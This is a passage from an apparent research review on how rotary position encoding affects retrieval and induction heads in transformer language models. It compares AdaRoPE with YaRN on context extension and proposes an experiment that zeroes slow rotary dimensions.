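The second and third rows differ only in whether the far-reaching heads rotate. Without rotation, the model scores 5 points higher on retrieval within the training length and 46 points higher on the needle test. This is the clearest evidence that rotation can interfere with retrieval. Part of the gap may come from the instability of small models, because both models whose far-reaching heads rotate also did badly on needles at 1,024 tokens, well within their training length.

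At 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary transformer found 99.8% of the same kind of needle at 2,048 tokens and none at 4,096, while the divided design without far-reaching rotation found practically all of them at both lengths. But the transformer had no extension method for contexts beyond its training length, and Wertheimer and colleagues found that YaRN alone could restore most of what a similar model lost at such lengths. Within the training length, the divided design scored 44.6 on more realistic retrieval and the transformer scored 40.2, a useful gain that does not suggest that rotation prevents retrieval.

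Removing rotation from the whole model hurts performance. In *AdaRoPE* (accepted at ICML), Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model with several position encodings. In each kind, the version with no position encoding had the lowest average on ordinary short tests. We would expect this if previous-token heads need rotation, as Barbero and colleagues proved for single heads.

AdaRoPE lets each head learn how fast its rotary pairs turn and how sharply its attention focuses as the input grows. Heads that share keys also share speeds. Wang and colleagues used AdaRoPE to extend Llama-3-8B's context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only the speed and focus settings on 100 texts. The table gives RULER scores.

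| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

YaRN had no training on those texts, so the comparison favours AdaRoPE. After the model was trained on a further 600 million tokens with each method, the gap at a context length of 64,000 tokens shrank to 7.5 points (69.1 against 61.6).

A test on the smaller SmolLM-2-1.7B separates the benefit of letting heads differ from the benefit of learning the speeds. At 64,000 tokens, the model scored 15.8 when each head had its own speeds, 10.7 when all heads shared one learned set, and 11.5 with YaRN. Learned speeds beat YaRN only when the heads could differ, as one would expect if some heads match content and others track position. Wang and colleagues did not report what speeds the retrieval heads learned, and the averages by layer don't suggest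 a simple rule. Deeper layers learned slower rotation in models trained from scratch, but faster rotation than YaRN's when Wang and colleagues extended an existing model.

The evidence favours a compromise between the two views. Heads that attend to distant tokens seem to work as well or better without rotation, but the model as a whole needs rotation to track the order of nearby tokens. A large rotary base achieves much of the same effect in an ordinary transformer, though it leaves many dimensions of the retrieval heads unused.

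### What this implies for induction heads

If the matching step of induction works at any distance, it should depend on the same slow pairs as retrieval. Zeroing those pairs in induction heads should then stop a model from repeating random tokens across a long gap. This prediction does not appear to have been tested directly. Bayram's experiments measured only needle recall and perplexity, and Shi and colleagues did not compute induction scores.

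HeadMem comes closest to testing this prediction. Its heads in Llama-3.1-8B behave like induction heads even though Ma and colleagues leave rotation out of the matching step. The earlier layers still use rotation while they process the document, so previous-token heads can record at each position which token came before it. The matching step of something like induction therefore works in HeadMem's heads without information about distance. This fits the prediction, but it does not show that the slow pairs do the matching when the model runs normally.

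Even a successful test would say little about whether retrieval heads are induction heads. Any head that matches content across widely varying distances should need slow pairs, including echo heads and heads that match whole words. Qwen2.5-7B already illustrates this. Its retrieval heads depended on their slow dimensions far more than OLMo-2's did, yet the ones that HeadMem found look like echo heads. (The two studies used different detectors, so they may not be the same heads.)

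A comparison across distances would be more informative. At a base of 500,000, pair 32 rotates by 0.07 radians over 50 tokens but makes 11 full turns over 50,000. An induction head that matched tokens through such middle pairs would do very well on the usual test with short blocks and fail on a long document. One that matched through the slowest pairs would succeed at both and could be classified as a retrieval head. Researchers could check this by zeroing the slow dimensions of the strongest induction heads and having the model repeat random tokens over short and long gaps. If only the heads that rely on slow pairs also retrieve needles, the two kinds of head would differ mainly in range. If many induction heads rely on slow pairs and still don't retrieve needles, range cannot fully explain the difference.
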